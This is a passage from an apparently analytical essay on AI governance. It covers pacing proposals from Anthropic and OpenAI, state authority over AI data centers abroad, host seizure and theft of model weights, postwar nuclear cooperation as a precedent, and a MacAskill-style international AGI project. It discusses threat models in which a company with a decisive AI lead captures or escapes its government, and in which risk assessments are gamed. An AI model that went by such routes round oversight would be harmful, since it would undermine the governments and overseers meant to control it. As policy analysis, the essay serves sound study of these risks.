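A company could also get its way without defying its government. It could lobby for rules that suit it and sell officials systems they come to rely on, until the government rarely refused it anything important. This would require neither secrecy nor a tenfold speedup, and every step could be legal.

Companies already help write the rules. Anthropic wrote the draft bill with the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. Damage of more than $1 billion would also meet the threshold, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), and the Commerce Department would have to persuade a judge that the danger was imminent. Neely (2026), in *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, credits the company with proposing a test that a court could enforce. He also warns that a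 regulated company tends to propose a standard it can meet, and that much depends on how the unpublished draft defines "imminent" and who has to prove what. A company quietly building a decisive lead might never meet the test, because no particular group of people would be in imminent danger.

The US government could come to depend on AI companies even if nobody planned it. Officials kept using Anthropic's models while the government was fighting the company in court. If the government also bought shares in AI companies, as some officials have discussed, any rule that slowed the leading company would cost the Treasury money.

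The British East India Company had more military power and political influence than any modern firm. By the early nineteenth century it governed much of India and had an army of about 200,000 men, and many members of Parliament had owned its shares. It still lost its independence, in stages. In 1773, when the company was nearly bankrupt, Parliament lent it £1.4 million and imposed the first serious controls on how it ruled. In 1784 a government board took over supervision of its political affairs, in 1813 it lost its monopoly on trade with India, and in 1858 the Crown took over its territories. The process took 85 years, and Parliament was able to begin it when the company needed money, which a company with a decisive AI lead might never need.

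Competition for influence is the best reason to doubt that a company could capture its government. Rival AI firms, cloud providers and chipmakers lobby against each other, and politicians can win votes by opposing all of them. But competition restrains a company only while it has serious competitors, as Anthropic did when the Pentagon dropped it and OpenAI was a rival. Capture is more plausible than open escape, because a captured government would not want to use its powers against the company, whereas a company that defied its government would have to act faster than the government could use those powers.

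### The statements of November 30, 2026

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes a law to address hidden, accelerating research. It has five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that helps build its successors, and a rule that stronger models must have better safeguards. He rejects a complete pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then develop powerful AI first.

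In June, Anthropic asked for governments to have the power to block dangerous deployments (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*). Amodei's new proposal also covers work inside companies, which would have to assess the risks before each training run and before using a model internally, and report serious incidents publicly (UA.News, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*). He also supports "blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds" if safety has not kept up (quoted in WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). No existing US law clearly lets officials stop a training run for that reason.

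Under the speed limit, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to develop a more capable one. *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model* (Gupta) quotes Amodei comparing the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor. Even if training took no time, a 60-day wait would allow at most six rounds of self-improvement a year, and a 90-day wait at most four. Anthropic finished its three unreleased models in about four months, a rate of nine a year. During the wait, the company could continue its research with its older models, at the speed they allowed.

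A wait of that length would also give officials roughly as long to examine a model as they took to respond to Mythos. It would help only if they knew the model existed, so the speed limit depends on the evaluators inside the company. According to Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, companies promised those evaluators the same access as employees but have not fully granted it, because they also want to protect their trade secrets. He also worries that companies could game the risk assessments. Anthropic already wrote one safety framework to comply with California's AI law, SB 53, alongside the policy it actually follows.

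Anthropic has voluntarily started a shorter version of the wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at more capable successors, though safety, security and alignment work is exempt. A 14-day wait alone would allow up to 26 rounds a year. Amodei also postponed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building the company's next model, from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. WPXI reports that he called the delay substantial because the leading American developers are usually only a few months apart and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to 12 months. Smaller research projects continue in the meantime, according to UA.News.

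*Same Song, New Ticker*, a critic's post on the blog Tech Trenches, argues that outsiders cannot check either measure. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see the day pretraining starts, and the company decides which work counts as safety research. The critic still believes that Anthropic moved the date, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. Index funds were also due to buy the stock at that day's close, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought about the delay.

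Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published their own essay the same day. *People must remain in control of the future* proposes limits on how far AI may surpass people, which could loosen as safety methods improve. Before passing each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. At the first threshold, it would mainly have to show that people could still monitor what the model did. Altman and Brockman favor using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, to locate the thresholds, and OpenAI has published its own scores.

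They want shared standards because OpenAI now makes costly safety decisions without knowing whether its competitors are doing the same. But they give government no role, writing only that society must decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence. Constantin (2026) observes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they also leave open where the first limit should be, who would check compliance and what would happen to a company that broke the rules. A company could sign up to such a standard and still escape its government if only its competitors checked compliance.

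Both proposals come from companies that are months apart. Each would lose ground by slowing down alone, so both have reason to want a limit that applies to everyone. A company about to automate its research would have less reason to want one, because a legally required wait would set it back more than any of its rivals. Trump and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, have already rejected Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, according to The Indian Express. If Congress wants the power to stop a training run, it will find the companies easier to persuade while the race is still close.

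## Who has authority over AI data centers abroad

A company that moves its data centers abroad would still have to obey its home government, and would also have to obey the host country's, which controls the police, the land and usually the electricity. A third country may also have authority because it licensed the chips. For the best AI chips, the licensing country is nearly always the United States, because American firms design them.

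In October 2026 Nebius, a cloud company based in Amsterdam, signed a preliminary agreement to use up to 50 megawatts (MW) at a planned campus in Oxagon, on Saudi Arabia's Red Sea coast. DataVolt, a Saudi firm, will own and run the site, according to EnterpriseAM's *Humain signs Nebius for up to 50 MW* (2026). Saudi Arabia could close the site, the Dutch government could give Nebius orders, and Washington could block further chip exports to the site if Nebius uses American chips there.

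### What each state can do

| State | Fastest action | Time to take effect | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host country | Cut the power or send in police | Minutes to hours | Read encrypted weights |
| Operator's home country | Order the company to shut down its systems | Hours to days | Enter the building |
| Country that licensed the chips | Refuse new chips, spare parts and support | Weeks to months | Switch off chips already installed |

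In March 2026, emergency crews in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) cut the power and backup generators at a data center run by Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), while responding to an attack, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). A host country could do the same to stop a model it feared.

The home country's power over a data center abroad depends on whether the company can still reach its machines. Anthropic switched off two models within hours of the US export letter in June, and an operator in California could shut down servers in Abu Dhabi just as quickly. But an order to shut them down would have no effect if the host country had already cut the network cables.

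Withdrawing a license is the slowest method, because installed chips keep working. But large clusters need constant repair. Unexpected faults interrupted Meta's training of Llama 3 on about 16,000 chips roughly every three hours. Without spare parts, software updates and engineers from the manufacturer, a site would gradually lose capacity. The United States is both the home country and the licensing country for an American company in the Gulf, so Washington can use both powers at once.

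### The UAE campus and Humain

The largest American AI project in the Gulf is the UAE-US AI Campus in Abu Dhabi, announced during Trump's visit in May 2025. Its planned capacity is 5 gigawatts. G42, an Emirati AI company, leads the project. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president, controls G42. A framework between the two governments, described in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), reserves the computing power for large American cloud companies and other approved providers.

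Construction started on a 1 GW section called Stargate UAE, which OpenAI and the American software company Oracle are to operate. It will cost $30 billion, and its first 200 MW was due to start up in 2026, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes that phase as almost finished. OpenAI was expected to take about a fifth of the whole campus but had not signed a lease by September, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*.

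Humain, Saudi Arabia's state AI company, is targeting 1.7 GW of capacity in 2027, 3 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, which is more than its current orders would fill. Its expanded agreement with Nvidia in October covers up to 84 MW, about 5 percent of the 2027 target. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 MW of that is for an unnamed American customer. By September, Humain was already selling computing on Nvidia and AMD chips, according to TelecomTV's *Tareq Amin’s Humain flexes its AI muscle*.

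| | UAE campus | Humain |
|---|---|---|
| Planned capacity | 5 GW | 3 GW by 2030 |
| Position in late 2026 | First 200 MW almost finished | Nvidia and AMD systems in use; 14 MW more due by the end of the year |
| Who controls it | G42, under the national security adviser | Public Investment Fund (51%) and Saudi Aramco (49%) |
| Foreign users | OpenAI expected to take about a fifth | Unnamed US customer (50 MW); Nebius (up to 50 MW, preliminary) |

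Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund and its national oil company, which bought its stake on November 1, own Humain, according to Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*. In both countries, then, the ruling family could impose its decisions at many sites by instructing a company it already controls, without seizing them.

The United States has used chip export licenses to set terms for AI data centers abroad. Press reports in May 2025 described a preliminary deal that would let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. In return, the UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in OpenAI's American data centers. In November 2025 the Commerce Department allowed G42 and Humain each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, if they met security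 and reporting requirements.

Humain's latest order includes about 6,000 Blackwell chips that need 14 MW, or 2.3 kW each. At that rate, the 35,000 chips G42 is permitted would use about 80 MW, less than half of the first 200 MW in Abu Dhabi, which could hold about 86,000. Washington's leverage would shrink as a campus filled up, although the host would need new licenses every few years to replace outdated chips.

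### The Iranian attacks of 2026

On March 1, during its war with the United States and Israel, Iran hit two AWS data centers in the UAE with drones, and another drone landed near a third in Bahrain and damaged it. Two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region went offline. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, citing the Uptime Institute, calls this the first confirmed military attack on a major cloud provider. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the outages disrupted banking and payments.

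The damage got worse in April, when a second zone failed in Bahrain and the whole region there went offline. In September AWS announced that it could not recover data that customers had kept only in Bahrain or in one of the UAE zones. Most customers had already moved their work elsewhere because AWS had begun urging them to leave in March, according to Help Net Security's *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (2026).

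Iran also threatened Stargate UAE in an April video that included a map of the campus's supposed location. Two people told Reuters the real site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops. Officials now expect to finish the first phase there and spread the rest of the campus across the country. They are considering underground halls, blast-resistant concrete and air defenses, and may put the most sensitive data inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

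Security concerns delayed OpenAI's lease, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI freezes mega-deal for Abu Dhabi data center*, but Amazon and Microsoft are continuing with their plans in Saudi Arabia. OpenAI also remains in the region. By early November it had signed agreements in Abu Dhabi on energy, investment and public services, and Lee (2026), in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment*, reports that funds in the region were discussing a share of a $20 billion to $30 billion financing round. Investors in OpenAI get little formal control, but the company would listen to them if it needed their money.

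The attacks have made operators depend more on their hosts, who must now provide air defense as well as electricity. The UAE government also wants to watch operators more closely. In November its cybersecurity chief, Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, said that data centers must be secured as "sovereign assets" and that protection must extend to every vendor with remote access, according to Khaleej Times' *UAE's AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026). This is sensible protection against hackers, but an American company would also use remote access to shut down its servers on orders from Washington, so a host that controlled that access could block the order.

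### Laws that cross borders

Congress passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, during a court case over emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. The Act requires cloud and communications companies subject to US law to obey valid warrants for customer data they control, even if the data is in another country. A prosecutor with a warrant could make an American provider hand over files stored in Abu Dhabi without asking the UAE. Britain and Australia have agreements with the United States that let each side's investigators request data directly from the other's companies, but neither Gulf state has one.

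Investigators could use the CLOUD Act to get copies of files, perhaps including a customer's model weights if they were evidence in a criminal case. The Act gives them no power to run the chips or direct research. It would also be useless once a host country had taken over the servers, because the company would no longer control the data it was required to hand over.

A data embassy limits what the host country can do. Estonia keeps copies of important government records in a data center in Luxembourg under a 2017 agreement, and Luxembourg's officials may not enter the Estonian premises without permission. Bahrain passed a law in 2018 that applies the law of a foreign customer's home country to data the customer stores in Bahrain. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in 2025 that would let foreign governments and cloud customers keep their data in the kingdom under foreign law.

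A company could use such a law to argue that a host had no right to inspect its weights. But the host could still cut the electricity, and the company would have to rely on the host's promise in a crisis, when the host had the most reason to break it. Bahrain's law also did not protect data centers there from drones.

The proposed Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would require advanced chips to include a way to verify their location before they can be exported. One method is for a trusted server to send a chip a coded message and time the reply. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,000 kilometers of the server. Using several servers can narrow down the area.

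Location checks could reveal that someone had smuggled chips from Abu Dhabi to China, but not that a host had taken over the building, because the chips would not have moved. A remote off switch would solve that problem, but Nvidia opposes building one into its chips, arguing that hackers could use it too.

### If the host took over

Suppose an American company runs its newest model at a 200 MW data center in a Gulf state. During a regional war, the ruler sends soldiers to seize it. They cut the outside network cables but leave the power on.

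The ruler might steal the company's model weights. The company would normally encrypt the stored file and keep the keys at home, but the weights have to be readable inside the chips while the model runs. If the servers stayed on, the ruler's engineers might be able to copy the weights from memory, though some newer chips would make this harder by protecting data in use. Cutting the power would be the fastest way to stop the model, but it would also erase the memory, so the ruler would lose the best chance of copying the weights.

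The host would be more certain to gain the chips. The site could hold about 86,000 of them, and the host could use them immediately to run models that companies such as DeepSeek have published. Training a new frontier model would be much harder, because it needs experienced researchers and a large cluster that keeps working for weeks. Washington could stop sending parts and blacklist the host's companies, and the site would slowly decline.

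The company would lose little computing power if the host seized a 200 MW site. OpenAI alone leased a 10 GW campus in August, and 200 MW is 2 percent of that (Deutscher 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). Theft of the model's weights could matter far more, because a single copy is enough to run the model. A model with two trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. The host would then have the leader's model and tens of thousands of chips to run it on.

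Even so, the host would have only the version of the model that existed on the night of the takeover. After 120 days at the tenfold research speed imagined earlier, the company would be ahead of that copy by more than three years of progress at the old pace. The host would have to use the copy quickly, or use it to speed up its own research, for which it might lack the staff.

The effect on the company would also depend on what the site was doing. If it was answering users' questions, the company could send those questions to other data centers with spare chips, as many AWS customers moved their work in March. If it was training a model, the company could restart from its last saved copy, but only after finding a similarly large cluster. Companies can limit both dangers by training at home and using only older models abroad. Automating research would weaken that precaution, because the researchers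 would be copies of a running model, and a company short of chips would be tempted to run its strongest model anywhere it could.

A Gulf ruler would risk much more than his supply of chips by doing this. The UAE and its neighbors have relied on American weapons and troops for their defense, and a ruler under attack from Iran would be unlikely to want to lose both. He might take the risk if he believed that the company was about to gain power over his own country, or that the United States would soon stop protecting him.

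### Clusters in allied countries

Britain, Japan, Norway, France and Canada are treaty allies of the United States, and their governments are less likely than others to send soldiers into an American data center. They could still do so lawfully. In Britain, the Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets ministers requisition property in a serious emergency, though Parliament must approve the regulations within seven days. Hosting in an allied country therefore gives a company more warning and better courts, but the host government keeps its power over the site.

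Some of these countries have their own clusters. Britain paid for Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips, about a sixteenth of what the first phase in Abu Dhabi could hold. Japan has a public AI supercomputer run by a government research institute, and Canada committed about C$2 billion to domestic computing in 2024. In France, the AI company Mistral is building its own data centers. Close allies can generally buy advanced American chips without a license, so the US government has no license to withdraw, and it cannot order a British university or a French company to switch the chips off.

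Norway has mostly provided a location for data centers. In July 2025 the British firm Nscale and the Norwegian group Aker announced one near Narvik, with 230 MW in its first stage and OpenAI as its planned first customer. The Norwegian government could shut down the site, but it would have no say in what OpenAI did with its models elsewhere.

A host country has little leverage over a company that has enough chips elsewhere. Suppose a company with a decisive lead has 10 GW of data centers, and one allied country hosts 500 MW of it. If that country cut off the electricity, the company would lose 5 percent of its compute. Five allies hosting 1 GW each could together cut off half, but they would have to agree to act at the same time. A fast takeoff would make their threat somewhat stronger, since the company could not build replacement data centers within weeks.

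An ally could bargain more effectively before construction starts, especially if the company is short of electricity at home. The ally could ask for a reserved share of the computing power, as the UAE did, or for early access to new models. Once the site is built, a threat to shut it down is hard to use twice, because the company would build its next data center elsewhere. Japan may have a better bargaining position as a supplier of materials and machines that chipmakers cannot easily replace, although a shortage would take months to affect existing data centers.

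A host country has a formal say in how the leading company or government uses its AI only if that leader has agreed not to act without the host's consent, and no published hosting deal includes such a promise. An ally would be more independent if it held a copy of the model's weights and enough of its own chips to run them. It could then use the model without permission, so a leader that wanted to keep its advantage would have a strong reason to refuse it a copy.

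## How American, British and Canadian nuclear cooperation broke down after 1945

An ally that wants a share in a decisive AI lead needs a promise that the leading country will keep even after it no longer needs the ally's help. The atomic bomb is the one well-documented case of allies pooling their work on a decisive weapon. Britain gave the United States its early research and many of its best physicists. In 1943 it received a veto over the bomb's use, which it lost less than five years later.

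### The merger that Britain passed up

In 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only 1 to 10 kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can sustain a chain reaction. Other scientists had assumed it would take tons. Britain's MAUD committee reported in July 1941 that a bomb was feasible, perhaps within two years. The American project was behind, and its head had locked the British reports in a safe.

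In October 1941 Roosevelt suggested to Churchill that the two countries might run their atomic work jointly. Churchill did not reply until December, and the projects stayed separate. British officials doubted American security, although a Soviet spy had already reached the British project. They also feared that the United States would withdraw from world affairs after the war and leave Britain to face the Soviet Union alone.

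Britain's bargaining position then weakened quickly. In July 1942 Sir John Anderson, the minister responsible for the British atomic project, warned Churchill that Britain's early research was "a dwindling asset". Roosevelt's science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, soon persuaded him that the United States could manage alone, and in December he restricted what Americans could share. Britain stopped sending scientists, and the Americans stopped sharing altogether. British planners estimated that a project of their own would take 20,000 workers and half a million tons of steel, and would probably finish too late to affect the war in Europe.

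### What the leaders promised

By March 1943 Bush and Conant had decided that a few British scientists would be useful enough to justify showing them weapon designs. Churchill was also pressing Roosevelt in person. On August 19 the two leaders signed the *Quebec Agreement* (1943). They promised never to use the bomb against each other, and that "we will not use it against third parties without each other's consent". They also agreed not to give anyone else information about the bomb without each other's approval.

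In return, Churchill gave up any claim to industrial or commercial benefits beyond what the American president considered fair. A president could therefore decide how far British industry used atomic energy after the war.

A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and one Canadian would agree the program of work and allocate scarce materials. Canada did not sign the agreement, but according to the Churchill Archives Centre (1943), Churchill sent its prime minister, Mackenzie King, a copy for his "most secret information". The committee met only eight times in the next two years, while the US Army ran the project. Britain had gained a formal share of authority over the use of the bombs, but not custody of them or control of the plants.

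The agreement provided for a full exchange of scientific information, but the partners would share information on designing and running large plants only under arrangements the committee approved case by case.

Britain exercised its right to approve or veto use of the bomb once, in July 1945, when it consented to its use against Japan. The two governments agreed, so nobody knows what the Americans would have done if Britain had refused.

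In September 1944, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, Roosevelt and Churchill made a broader promise that full collaboration for military and commercial purposes would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". Roosevelt died the following April. The American officials responsible for atomic policy then found they had no authenticated copy of the agreement, so the secretary of war had to ask the British for a photocopy.

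### The McMahon Act

In November 1945 President Truman, King and the new British prime minister, Clement Attlee, signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy. Attlee thought this included help with building a plutonium plant. Truman disagreed, and the committee deadlocked in April 1946. *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an extract from Truman's memoirs, reproduces his reply to Attlee, in which he said nobody had told him the memorandum meant that: "Had that been done, I would not have signed the memorandum."

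Attlee answered that Britain had left the plants to the Americans and concentrated on radar and jet engines because it believed the Americans would share what they learned. Truman interpreted the Quebec Agreement more accurately, since it contained very few commitments about plants, but Attlee was closer to the meaning of the Hyde Park agreement.

The American negotiators had other reasons to refuse. They worried about helping to build plutonium reactors in a country as exposed to attack as Britain, according to Arneson's State Department memo *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. They also pointed out that the United Nations Charter required members to register new treaties. A published agreement among three countries to share atomic secrets would have embarrassed them while they were asking the UN to put atomic energy under international control.

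Canada stayed out of the quarrel. Attlee urged King to take a strong position on the memorandum, but King declined, according to *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* (Acheson, 1946). The Canadian embassy wrote only that Canada had kept the Americans fully informed and had even let them keep an official permanently at Chalk River, Canada's main atomic site.

Congress ended the argument by passing the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on August 1, 1946. It is usually called the McMahon Act after its sponsor, Senator Brien McMahon. The act created the "restricted data" rules described earlier and made no exception for wartime allies. In June 1947 Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, complained that the United States had not kept the Quebec and Hyde Park arrangements. The American ambassador, Douglas (1947), reported in *The Ambassador in the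 United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State* telling Bevin that American law forbade full exchange.

### Uranium for information

Britain still had uranium the Americans needed. Since July 1946 the two countries had equally split new ore, most of it from the Belgian Congo. Britain had no working plant to use its half, so by late 1947 it had a stockpile of about 3,200 tons while the American program ran short.

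Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper had meanwhile learned of the consent clause and wanted it removed. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* records a November 1947 meeting at which Vandenberg warned that he would propose conditions on long-term aid to Britain if it did not give way on the clause and the uranium. Britain badly needed that aid, which became part of the Marshall Plan.

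British negotiators arrived in Washington with instructions not to ship any uranium, but they went home to consult and returned ready to agree. On January 7, 1948, the three countries recorded an informal arrangement, the modus vivendi, in the committee's minutes. It ended the consent clause and gave the United States the Congo's entire output for two years, as well as much of the British stockpile. Britain got an exchange of information in nine areas. Lovett (1948), in *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, told Congress's atomic energy committee, "We stand to learn more than we give."

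The Americans chose an informal arrangement partly because it did not need the Senate's approval. Thirty-six years later, the British prime minister told Parliament that the arrangement had never been formally terminated (Hansard, 1984).

Attlee tried to recover some of the veto during the Korean War, after Truman's remarks to reporters raised fears that he might use the bomb in China. On December 7, 1950, Truman told him privately that he would not consider using it without consulting Britain. According to Jessup (1950), in *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*, Attlee asked whether to put this in writing, and Truman refused, saying that writing would not improve a man's word. Truman's advisers then got him to replace the promise with a public statement that he wished to keep Attlee informed. They left the promise out of the American minutes, but the British kept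 it in their file copy.

Britain gained more influence where it had physical control. In January 1952 Truman and Churchill announced that any emergency use of American bomber bases in Britain would be a matter for joint decision. That gave Britain some say over bombers on its own territory, but none over bombers flying from elsewhere.

### Why the promises did not last

Secrecy was one cause. Congress did not learn of the Quebec Agreement until 1947, according to the International Churchill Society (2013), so it wrote the McMahon Act without knowing what two presidents had promised. McMahon reportedly told Churchill in 1952 that there would have been no such act if he had seen the agreement. Congress might have kept the promise to share information, but it probably would not have accepted the consent clause, which gave Britain a veto. Vandenberg and Hickenlooper tried to remove that clause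 as soon as they knew about it. Roosevelt could probably grant the veto only because he did so in secret.

The agreement also bound the executive branch but not Congress. Congress passed a statute that broke Roosevelt's promises, so Truman did not have to break them openly himself.

Spy cases made sharing look dangerous. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, defected with evidence of espionage. In March 1946, while the McMahon bill was before Congress, the British arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had worked on the joint project in Canada. The governments discussed a closer partnership in 1949, but the talks collapsed after the arrest of Klaus Fuchs early in 1950. Donald Maclean, a British diplomat who had served as a secretary to the Combined Policy Committee, fled to Moscow in 1951. These cases hardened opinion, but they did not start the dispute,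 because the Americans had already cut Britain off in 1942.

Historians divide the blame differently. Margaret Gowing, the official historian of Britain's atomic project, observed that the idea of an independent British deterrent was already well entrenched in 1943, which partly supports American suspicions. Septimus Paul's *Nuclear Rivals* (2000) stresses the American wish to keep a monopoly. Graham Farmelo's *Churchill's Bomb* (2013) gives more weight to Churchill's failures, including his slow reply in 1941. The wish for a monopoly fits the American refusals of 1942 and 1946, but it does not explain the concessions of 1943 and 1948, when the Americans needed something from Britain.

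### What brought cooperation back

A small group of British ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb without American help. Britain tested it off the coast of Australia on October 3, 1952, in an explosion equal to about 25,000 tons of TNT. The test did not restore the partnership. The United States tested its first hydrogen device a month later, and Britain was again years behind.

On October 4, 1957, the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, which showed that its rockets could probably reach American cities. Eisenhower soon agreed to ask Congress to amend the Atomic Energy Act. Britain successfully tested a hydrogen bomb that November. Congress amended the Act in July 1958, and the United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which is still in force and lets them exchange nuclear materials, technology and weapon designs.

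Sputnik best explains the timing, since Britain had already been a nuclear power for five years without securing this much cooperation. Britain benefited when other allies did not because it had its own weapons. The amended law let the United States share sensitive design information only with a country that had already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons. Canada, a partner since 1943, had no bomb and did not qualify.

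Britain's location also helped it. In the late 1950s the United States had missiles that could reach the Soviet Union only from bases much closer to it than American territory. Britain hosted 60 of them from 1959 to 1963, and neither government could launch them without the other's agreement.

### A rule to test

The record suggests that a junior partner keeps its share only if it holds something the senior partner cannot replace, or if the senior partner has written its promise into law.

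| Year | What Britain could offer | US law | What Britain got |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942 | Little, in the view of Roosevelt's advisers | No promise | Americans stopped sharing |
| 1943 | A few valuable physicists | No promise | Renewed sharing and a veto on use |
| 1946 | Cooperation over uranium | Barred sharing | Half the new ore, but no plant designs |
| 1948 | A uranium stockpile and a claim on Congo ore | Barred most sharing | Information in nine areas, but no veto |
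| 1958 | Its own weapons and missile bases | Allowed sharing | Weapon designs and materials |

The 1948 bargain fits the pattern least well, because Britain gave up its veto even though the Americans could not quickly replace the uranium. Britain needed American money and protection more than the Americans needed the ore. An asset therefore gives its owner leverage only if the owner can withstand the consequences of withholding it. Britain's leverage was also temporary, because the Americans expected to depend less on imported ore within a few years.

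The rule would be wrong if a leading country kept a promise that was against its interests to an ally with neither leverage nor legal protection. Truman's private assurance to Attlee was such a promise, and his own officials withdrew it within a day. The evidence is limited, though, because all five cases concern the same two countries. It also doesn't show whether law or leverage matters more, because Britain had both in 1958.

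### How AI differs

Roosevelt could make promises about the bomb because his government owned the plants and the weapons, even where contractors ran the laboratories. A president does not hold a private AI company's model weights, so promising them to an ally would require the company's agreement or a new law, and the company's owners could sue. Congress would then be more likely to know about the promise, which could make it last longer. A company could also make its own agreement with an ally, subject to export rules.

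Model weights are much easier to share than a bomb program. William Penney and other British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, but Britain still needed more than five years to build its own plants and weapon. An ally with enough chips could run a copied model the day it arrived. The leading country could not recover the copy the way the United States recovered the uranium, so it would be reluctant to share one. The copy would also soon be out of date if the leader's research had sped up.

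Some allies hold a stronger asset than Britain's uranium. ASML, a Dutch company that depends on German optics, is the only commercial supplier of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. The United States could find more uranium by prospecting, but copying these machines would probably take many years. The Dutch government already licenses their export, so it could legally withhold them.

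The Netherlands might still find the threat hard to carry out. ASML uses important American parts, and Washington has used that dependence to influence where ASML sells its machines. The Netherlands also relies on American military protection, much as Britain relied on American aid in 1947. And a ban would take effect slowly, because the machines already in chip factories would keep running for some time.

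## How a coalition would take decisions

Britain had a veto over the atomic bomb, but the committee set up alongside it rarely met and had no procedure for settling disputes. A coalition that wanted to share control of a decisive AI lead would have to agree in advance who votes, how many votes a decision needs and who carries it out.

### A joint project on the Intelsat model

The most detailed plan is the philosopher William MacAskill's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), which proposes that a group of democratic governments build AGI together. He defines AGI as AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than human experts, a stricter definition than OpenAI's. The founding members would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus the Netherlands, Japan,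 South Korea and Germany, which are essential to the chip industry. He leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China more likely to join later.

Members would buy shares in the project and vote in proportion to them. The United States would hold 52 percent and the other eight founders 15 percent together. Another 10 percent would go to countries that agree not to train frontier models, and the project would sell the remaining 23 percent in stages to other governments and to companies, though companies would get no votes. Ordinary questions would need a simple majority, so the United States could decide them alone. Major decisions, such as choosing the company that builds the AI, setting limits on its values, and releasing a model or its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of at least six of the nine founders.

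The allies are protected mostly by the requirement that six founders consent. If unsold shares carry no votes, the United States would start with at least 52 of 77 votes (67.5 percent), enough to reach two-thirds by itself. The draft treaty that MacAskill attached to the plan mentions the two-thirds share but not the founders' consent. If governments signed it as written, the allies might have no say even on major decisions until other countries had bought enough shares.

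The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise be. Other companies could still train models using up to 10^27 arithmetic operations. Above that limit they would need the project's permission, and inspectors would check that the model could not do much to automate AI research. Private firms could keep building and selling smaller or more specialized models, but governments would control the research most likely to produce a decisive lead.

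MacAskill took the structure from Intelsat, which the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries founded in 1964 to run a worldwide satellite communications network. COMSAT, a private company set up by the US government, managed Intelsat, and other firms built the satellites. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), votes depended on telephone traffic, which gave the United States 60.1 percent of them at first and never less than 50.5 percent.

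Fourteen kinds of important decision needed the American votes plus another 12.5 percent of the vote. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent between them, so at least one European country had to agree. On budgets, contracts, launches and satellite equipment, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement, so Europe could delay those decisions but not block them. Members took most decisions unanimously anyway. A similar rule for AI would need a much shorter deadline, because at the tenfold research speed imagined earlier, 60 days would bring about 20 months of progress.

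The allies gained influence in 1973, when new terms capped the American vote at 40 percent and began to transfer management from COMSAT to Intelsat itself. The United States had promised in 1964 to renegotiate, in return for a quick agreement that favored it, and everyone expected its technological lead to shrink. MacAskill would also start with temporary terms and replace them within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever came first. But a lead based on automated research might grow during those five years, which would give Washington less reason to give up votes than it had in 1973.

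### CERN and an inspectorate

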